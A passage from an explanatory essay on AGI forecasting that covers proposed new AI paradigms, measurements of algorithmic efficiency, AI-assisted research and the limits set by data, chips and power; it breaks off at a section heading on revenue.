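Sutskever wants a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which knows little at first but can learn any job. This goal differs from most definitions of AGI, and he points out that a human wouldn't meet a definition that required already knowing how to do everything. In the same interview, he estimated that a system that learns as well as people do is five to 20 years away.

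### What is known about Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI after getting what the companies called rare access to its work, as Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports. Sutskever said only that SSI's research focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

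The deal will increase SSI's compute tenfold within a year. Sutskever had told Patel that researchers don't need the largest computers to test an idea, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. He explained the new investment by saying that SSI had research worth scaling. The two statements are consistent, because a small experiment can show that an idea is promising, but a competitive system still needs a large training run. They also mean that if the research succeeds, his age of research leads back to scaling.

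In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company's first model was about to appear. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relays speculation that the model updates its own parameters as it reads, which would be a form of continual learning. SSI had apparently not released it by October. Nvidia's willingness to invest is some evidence that SSI has interesting results, but Nvidia also sells the chips SSI will use. Other researchers can't test the method because they haven't seen it.

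### What the proposals keep, and what they have shown

| Proposal | What it keeps from the present recipe | What it changes | Largest public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Neural networks and large amounts of compute; Silver and Sutton's paper also leaves room for LLMs | The main source of data becomes the system's own actions, and learning continues during use | AlphaZero in board games, AlphaProof in mathematics |
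| Program search | Neural networks, often LLMs, to guide the search | The system learns a new task by finding a program instead of adjusting parameters | AlphaEvolve |
| Symbols with networks | LLMs or other networks to suggest steps | An exact, rule-based program carries out or checks the steps | AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof |
| Sutskever's research | Large amounts of compute | Unpublished, but meant to improve generalisation | None |

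AlphaProof appears twice because it both learns from experience and uses a symbolic checker. It also started with human proofs. The strongest systems combine the proposals with parts of the approach their advocates criticise. None of these demonstrations shows a system that keeps learning in an unfamiliar job and applies the lessons elsewhere, which Sutton and Sutskever consider the most important ability.

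All the successes also depend on a way to score attempts with little compute and almost perfect accuracy, such as the rules of chess, a proof checker or a program that tests a multiplication method. LLM developers face the same constraint when they choose tasks for RL, so changing the learning method doesn't remove it.

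## The middle view: new methods may arrive without breaking the trend

Demis Hassabis expects a large language model to be at least a key part of the first AGI, but he isn't sure how much else it will need. In 20VC's April interview, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), he thought there might be a "50/50 chance" that some missing parts still require breakthroughs. According to the transcript on Versolexis, he expects researchers to build any missing parts on top of LLMs, and he disagrees with LeCun on this point.

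Hassabis said today's models don't learn after release, plan poorly over long periods, and can fail an easy question when it is reworded. They also rely on what he called brute-force memory, which puts everything into one long input. Even so, he saw a very good chance that AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, would arrive within five years. The AI Corner reports that he has said elsewhere that he expects one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer or the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, and that he puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

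He also said that when he and Shane Legg started DeepMind in 2010, they extrapolated compute and algorithmic progress and predicted AGI in about 20 years. He thinks they are pretty much on track. If he is right, the forecast will have held even though nobody in 2010 could have described the transformer or reasoning models. But 2030 hasn't come yet. Hassabis also has an interest in the answer, because he credits Google's laboratories with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and his company looks stronger if new ideas matter.

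Sam Altman's bet on a successor to the transformer also fits this view. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that he described this bet to students in early 2026, and Marcus quotes him as advising them to use AI to look for the successor. Altman compared the expected gain to the transformer's improvement over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language before 2017.

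### Alexander's argument from waiting times

Scott Alexander goes further, arguing that people can forecast AGI by extrapolating from LLMs even if LLMs never reach AGI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he starts by asking how big a change AGI would need. His landmarks on the way to modern LLMs are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of thought in 2024. He says critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong at the transformer.

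Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for processes that nobody understands. Suppose that t years have passed since the last big advance, and that today is equally likely to be any point in the interval between that advance and the next. The chance that the next one comes within s more years is then

P = s / (t + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Alexander calculated the figures for the transformer and deep learning. The table adds two other dates from his list.

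| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of thought | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

This forecast gives good reason to doubt that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm, since it puts the chance of an advance comparable to the transformer at 25% by 2029. But it also leaves room for a long wait, because the chance doesn't reach 75% until the 2050s for an advance of that size and the 2070s for one comparable to deep learning.

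The rule also depends heavily on which advances are listed. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 50% chance of a comparable advance by 1985. The next advance on Alexander's list came in 2010, so the rule looks far too optimistic. Many researchers would add 1986, when backpropagation became widely known as a way to train networks with several layers, which would make the rule only slightly too optimistic. The later gaps on his list are seven, five and two years. Progress may be accelerating, as Alexander believes, since the field has far more researchers than before, or people may simply remember recent advances in more detail and list more of them.

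A new method also takes time to become useful. If the lag is two years, somebody has to invent a new architecture by 2029 for it to matter by 2031, which has a 25% chance under the rule. With no lag, the chance is 5/14, or 36%. With a lag of five years, as between the transformer and ChatGPT, the architecture would have to exist already.

Alexander replies that developers spent most of those five years building bigger models and now have the computers to scale up a new design quickly. This is partly right, but researchers also had to learn how to scale transformers, and they didn't settle on Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data until 2022. According to Dubach, the transformer succeeded because it ran well on the chips of the time, so a successor that runs poorly on today's chips could take much longer to scale up.

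#### What happens if scaling stalls first

Lindy's law alone doesn't justify extrapolating through a change of paradigm. A further argument is Astral Codex Ten's prediction that if LLMs stop improving, the leading laboratories will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, find one that works, and continue from where LLMs stopped.

Alexander applies Lindy's law to the trend itself in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Counting from 2019, rapid scaling has lasted seven years, so the law gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that it ends within two more. If it ends in 2029 and no one has found a successor to the transformer, the transformer will have gone 12 years without one. The law then gives a 4% chance of a successor within six months and a 50% chance that the wait lasts beyond 2041. Alexander's estimate of a "few months" for a successor therefore contradicts his own rule,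 unless a stall makes researchers search much more effectively.

He does give a reason to expect that. Leading laboratories have little incentive to risk money on alternatives while scaling works, so good ideas may be untested. The best example is from late 2024, when reports described trouble with larger pretraining runs shortly after OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was an old idea that became much more useful once there were good language models to apply it to.

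But one well-timed success doesn't establish a pattern. Investors have since put billions into LeCun's and Sutskever's companies, so at least some alternatives are no longer neglected, and none has yet matched LLMs at general cognitive work.

### Measuring better algorithms

If new methods have kept past progress on trend, their effect should appear in algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Researchers estimate it in three main ways.

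The simplest way to measure gains in training efficiency is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through them. With few models, the estimate can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

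Other researchers fit a formula to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with a version of the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

The two q terms describe how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its data, and the fit assumes that they grow exponentially over time. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that how much compute developers choose to spend may depend on how good their unpublished methods are. If developers with better methods also train bigger models, the fit can't properly separate the effects of the two. The Epoch AI essay, whose writer also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and says that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

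The third way is to train models with and without a particular improvement and compare the results. This identifies causes more reliably, but it is expensive, so the experiments are usually small.

The yearly estimates differ widely:

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from 2012 to 2023, formula fitted to many models | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Combined benchmark scores, formula fitted to many models | 6× | 2× to 50× |
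| Combined benchmark scores, read directly from pairs of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Models from 2023 to 2025, median of the fitted lines | 16× | not given |
| The same models, weighted average of the fitted lines | 60× | not given |

The two estimates from combined scores come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a single scale. The highest two are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Those two use the same data but differ by almost a factor of four because some performance levels count more than others in the 60× figure. For the following year, the post's author expected about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

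The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure excludes everything after pretraining, while MIRI's figures include it. MIRI also measures catch-up, or how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing result. Catching up is often easier than reaching a new level, because the later developer can train on an existing model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the original. That 3% excludes the compute spent on the larger model, and training on an existing model's output doesn't help anyone surpass the best model.

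Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures of 3× to 4× a year. One concerns training compute, and another comes from the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. These measure different things and could easily have differed, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

Epoch AI's essay puts algorithmic improvement at about 10× a year once later training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The author says the estimate might change depending on the day. Over five years, algorithms would improve by a factor of 32 at the low end of that interval and by more than 300 million at the high end. Compute is well measured, but forecasters who multiply it by algorithmic efficiency are relying on a number that is measured very poorly.

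### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency mostly to many incremental changes, and only partly to breakthroughs like the transformer. If that is right, forecasters can expect similar gains to continue, because a large field will keep producing small improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

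They trained small models of three kinds: a modern transformer, a transformer without four improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. Most individual improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them gives too high a total. By that method the modern transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

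The comparison changed as the models grew. The old and new transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later refinements were worth about as much at every size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept increasing, from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

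| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes included in the calculation | 2.6× | 12% |
| All of them together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or improvements that nobody tested could account for it.

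These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the level in the table. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the transformer a smaller gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. The 352-fold gain is doubtful, but it is easier to believe that a change can bring a larger gain at larger scale, because Gundlach and colleagues observed this in their own experiments.

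That finding creates a problem for effective compute. Suppose developers invented nothing after the transformer and its mixture-of-experts version, which uses only part of the network for each token, but kept training larger models. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the models' advantage over an LSTM would still grow by about 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of about two, so algorithmic progress measured against that baseline would be zero. A steady trend in algorithmic efficiency can therefore come from one old invention and growing budgets. If budgets stopped growing, much of the measured progress in algorithms might stop too, although forecasters usually treat the two as separate.

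#### How much came from data

Better training data is the other main candidate for the source of the efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI's author doubts that architecture alone explains this, because both models are recognisably transformers, and thinks much of the gain came from filtered and synthetic data.

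An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, supports this. It compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 with changes in public training data over roughly the same period. In 2019, a typical open dataset had about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers could use scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by classifiers that predict which text will improve a model. The changes in data mattered more than those in design, though the article calls it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant.

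This is compatible with the results on LSTMs, since GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a comparison that starts there can't include the gain from transformers. The size of the gain from data is still disputed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though that study claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset.

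#### What this means for the next method

Both sides of the middle view can use this evidence. The transformer was a single invention, but its benefits arrived gradually as developers scaled it up. This supports Alexander, because it shows that a new paradigm needn't cause a visible jump. But it also means that a smooth curve doesn't prove researchers were making breakthroughs at a regular rate, so forecasters can't count on the next one arriving on schedule.

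Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 77-fold gain is worth just under two years of progress, and even a 352-fold gain is worth about two and a half. This suggests that the new architecture Altman hopes for would bring AGI closer by a few years if it only saved compute. It would matter much more if it also allowed something that transformers can't do at any affordable size, such as continual learning.

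### Reasoning models as a test

Reasoning models are the best recent test of how a new method affects the trend. In late 2024, OpenAI built o1 by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to a pretrained transformer. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that early reasoning models improved scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The models also cost more to run.

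According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement in its leading models came from training done after pretraining.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a wider view. Like *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it combines many tests on one scale. The method treats each model as having an ability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and predicts the score as

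score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because some models have taken more than one benchmark, the fit can compare GPT-4 with a model that came out years later and took mostly harder ones.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. The data ran to December 2025. The best score kept rising at a similar rate, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

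#### The trend absorbed the new method

On one reading, forecasters should have expected reasoning models. Aschenbrenner had included such improvements in his forecast months before o1 appeared, without knowing exactly what they would be. A gain equivalent to ten times more compute is about one year of growth in effective compute, well within the error of most forecasts. The index also went back to rising steadily, but at a faster rate. Anyone who stopped extrapolating because pretraining was in trouble would have made worse forecasts than someone who kept extrapolating.

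#### The new method bent the trend

The other reading is based on the size of the change. Between April 2024 and September 2026, the index would have gained about 19 points at the old rate, compared with 36 at 15 points a year. The extra 17 points equal about two years of progress at the old rate, so a straight-line forecast made in April 2024 would now be about two years behind.

A one-time gain can't easily explain this. If the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in effective compute, then at the old rate it should have added about eight points once and left the slope unchanged. The extra gain is already twice that. Either the new method kept adding points as developers scaled up RL, or something else, such as data, improved at the same time. The estimated date of the change is April 2024, about five months before o1's first public version, which suggests a second cause, but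 such estimates are seldom that precise.

It's also unclear whether the trend would have continued without reasoning models. Dubach recounts that Orion, OpenAI's big pretraining run at the time, reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training but improved much less over the rest, and that OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. If that was typical, the trend would have flattened without a new method, and extrapolation worked only because one arrived in time.

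The bent-trend reading fits the numbers better, but it still leaves forecasting difficult because the same kind of surprise can also slow progress. If growing RL compute raised the slope, the budget limit that Ord described may lower it again. Both readings also concern a modest change of method. Reasoning models kept the transformer, pretraining and the existing data centres, so their smooth arrival is weak evidence that a successor replacing all three would arrive as smoothly.

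### Could AI find the next method?

The next method might also come sooner than Lindy's law suggests because researchers can search for it with AI's help, as Altman advises. AI already does part of the research at the companies that build it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

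AI systems have also improved AI training directly. As Dubach describes, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a short program that lets an agent change training code, run a five-minute experiment and keep what works. It found about 20 improvements to code he had already tuned carefully, and together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by 11%.

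These savings are real but small compared with the transformer's. METR (2026) tried to measure how far agents can take this kind of work before people become better value. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR estimated the budget above which people achieve more than agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, it put this horizon between zero and $3,000, so agents were the better choice for at most about the first 1% of improvement. The result is preliminary, and people had already made most of the easy improvements in this contest.

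#### When the loop would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. Economists and forecasters usually describe the difference using r, the returns to research. When all the research done so far doubles, algorithmic efficiency increases by a factor of 2^r.

Suppose AI does all the research and its speed rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is 1.2, because each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and slows down if r is 0.8, because each takes 15% longer. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's essay.

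The essay also argues that those estimates contain two opposing errors. Many assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but if the rate is tenfold, r would be about twice as high. They also count gains from bigger training runs as gains from research. If growing compute was responsible for half of the measured progress, r falls by half, which cancels the first correction. The author now considers a self-sustaining explosion less likely than before but still possible, and puts the chance of something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of progress in a year at about 15%.

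METR found that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This shows that AI can speed up research now, but it doesn't settle the question either, because a loop with r below 1 would also begin with a speed-up.

#### The conceptual leap

A common objection is that current systems are good at improving known methods but bad at inventing new ones. The contests and tools described above all give the system a score to optimise. Proposing a new paradigm often means arguing that the field should pursue a different goal, which no existing score rewards. Agents also still do badly on open-ended research questions.

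Small experiments make the problem worse. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important method may look modest in a small test, and that some methods could reduce performance until somebody scales them up. A program that keeps whatever improves a five-minute run would discard those methods. It would probably have kept the transformer, which was already several times more efficient than the LSTM at small sizes. But it would have missed the benefit of Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters, because Chinchilla's recipe and Kaplan's perform almost equally well in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

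But Chinchilla is also the best reply to the objection. In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, it was the second most valuable change of the period, and DeepMind found it by training over 400 models and carefully measuring the results. That took no obvious conceptual leap, and an automated researcher might do such work well. The reasoning models of 2024 likewise combined RL, pretraining and step-by-step reasoning, all of which researchers already had. If the next method is of this kind, AI might find it by systematic testing. A system that learns continually may need a less familiar idea, and AI has no comparable record of producing one.

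Even an AI with excellent ideas would need large experiments to find out which ones work. Hassabis told 20VC that researchers have to test a new algorithm at a reasonable scale because otherwise it may fail in the main system. He named compute as the biggest bottleneck. When the next method arrives therefore depends partly on how much compute developers have left for experiments after training and running their existing models.

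## Whether data, chips, power and money can keep growing

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A shortage of text, chips, electricity or money could end that growth, and so could a decision to slow down.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how much public text people have written. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

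They then adjusted this figure for quality and repetition. They thought developers could use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting performance, but that training on the same text several times could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. If a quarter of the text is usable and repetition triples its effect, 510 trillion tokens become about 380 trillion. They projected that training sets would match the usable stock in 2028, at around 400 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 2026 to 2032.

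A simpler calculation gives a similar date. Training N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND FLOP. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so

C = 0.3D², or D ≈ √(3.3C)

By this formula, a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 41 trillion tokens. A stock of 300 trillion runs out at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 54 times more compute. At fivefold growth a year, that takes two and a half years from mid-2025. The table changes one assumption at a time:

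| Assumption | Compute at which text runs out | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion tokens, 20 per parameter, fivefold growth | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Around the start of 2028 |
| Only 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Second half of 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Mid-2029 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Around the start of 2027 |
| Threefold growth | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Early 2029 |
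| Half of all training compute goes to RL | 5.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Mid-2028 |

A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text changes the date it runs out by less than three years, because compute grows with the square of the data. Developers often train smaller models on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla recipe suggests, because smaller models cost less to run. This uses up the text sooner.

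All these dates are based on the assumption that training runs have kept growing since Grok 4. In spring 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Companies seldom disclose the size of their runs or their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how close the leading models are to the limit.

### Finding more data

The estimate already accounts for repetition, so a forecaster shouldn't count it again. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social networks and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and no single company holds it all. The team also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

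Images and video are a more realistic source of data. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is 440 trillion tokens, about as many as in the unfiltered text. But one model in the study uses 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the same material would be 20 quadrillion tokens without containing any more information, so token counts are a poor guide to how much a model can learn from images and video. Even if this material is as useful as text, doubling the data supports only four times as much compute, or about ten months of growth. Researchers also don't know how much video improves a model's reasoning in language.

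### Synthetic data and model collapse

Models can also generate training data. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The best-known danger of training on generated text is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. When they trained each model on the previous model's output, rare material disappeared and the outputs became less varied and less realistic.

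For example, suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and each model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease. After ten generations, the chance that no document mentions the disease is about 84%, even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

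This happens because each generation's text replaces the previous generation's. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stayed bounded when they kept the human text and added synthetic text to it. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so the early experiments are a poor guide to what will happen to their models. But avoiding collapse is not enough to keep models improving, because synthetic text that only paraphrases a model's training data may add little for the next model to learn.

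Synthetic data helps most in work that a program can check, because developers can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI estimated what it would cost to do this for a whole pretraining run. Suppose the new model gets ten times the training compute of the model that writes its data. The older model then has about 1/3.16 as many parameters. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and the study assumes ten times more reasoning to raise the quality of the text:

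2 × 10 / 3.16 ≈ 6.3 FLOP per token, for each parameter of the new model

Training on that token takes six, so using synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would delay a forecast by only five months. However, the study calls the use of synthetic data very speculative, and nobody had yet shown that it works for pretraining at the largest scale.

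RL trains a model directly on its own attempts. Genewein and colleagues think that such experience, in simulations and the real world, may overcome a data shortage relatively smoothly. But a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, while ordinary text gives the model something to learn from at every token. Developers therefore need enormous numbers of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

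The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* points to signs that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that the model already acquired in pretraining. If so, RL can't replace missing text for long. OpenAI's 18 months of progress on a single pretrained model show that there was a lot to bring out, but not whether there is a limit. The text shortage is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics and coding soon, but it could matter much more for work that can't be scored easily.

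### What is physically possible by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study also estimated that chips, power, data and latency would probably allow a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in late 2029.

| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest possible run |
|---|---|---|
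| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within training | Not a supply limit | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

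The H100 is an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit of computing capacity. The last row is included because a training run processes its data in batches, one after another, and adding chips can never reduce the time for a batch to zero.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training to last three times longer. Power demand would then rise by a factor of 5,000/24, or about 200, to roughly 6 gigawatts. If no single site could supply that much, developers could divide the work among distant data centres. Synchronising a network spanning the United States would take about a tenth of a second, which Epoch AI considers manageable.

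So far, construction has kept up with these estimates. By spring 2026 Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power, already within the range the study gave for 2030. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity they add each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, the world total will pass 100 million during 2027. The study's median estimate for the chips available for training in 2030 is also 100 million, although much of the world total will be used to serve users instead of for training.

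The growth rate has fallen, though. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to another Epoch AI dataset. xAI's Colossus 2 reached the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects nothing meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites more than three times that size should follow around the start of 2028. In the 2030 study, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses about 20 million H100 equivalents. By the same ratio, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times Grok 4's. The next big increase in training compute is therefore possible without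 a new data centre, but it would take up a site that several companies share.

#### Power, memory and customers

Electricity is more a problem of time than of cost. The 2030 study estimates that power infrastructure would add about 40% to the cost of the chips. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait for a grid connection in the United States has reached five years. Epoch AI later projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought companies would probably find the chips and the capital but might not find enough power.

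Memory is getting scarcer too. It accounts for 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Running many agents at once requires a lot of memory because each agent's working data takes up space.

Serving customers and training new models compete for the same machines. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, and that even this would not meet demand. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion. Better chips and software help, and capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

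### When training compute stops measuring progress

GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5, but its training run was probably smaller, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It attributes the decrease to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training for a smaller model. A jump as big as those between earlier GPT models would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

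GPT-5 nevertheless set a new record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Anyone who predicted its ability from training compute alone would have expected a decline. Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to resume with GPT-6, so the break may have been temporary. Still, developers can improve their models for a year or so without larger training runs, so a pause in compute growth doesn't prove that progress has stopped.

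Laboratories also use their chips for more than their largest training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, based on media accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference used roughly equal amounts of power across the industry. These shares can change. If a company's total compute quadruples while the share for training falls from a half to a quarter, its training compute only doubles.

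Inference is a further problem for any forecast with a fixed training threshold. Suppose AGI takes a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP if the model does little reasoning before it answers. If ten times more reasoning is worth ten times more training, as the 2030 study assumes, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would also be enough. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that about 17 months earlier. But each task would then take many times more compute, so they could run far fewer copies. The first AGI could therefore arrive before the forecast date but do little of the world's work until it becomes cheaper to run. Forecasters need to state how much inference they allow per task, and those who use only training compute usually don't.

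### What revenue has to do

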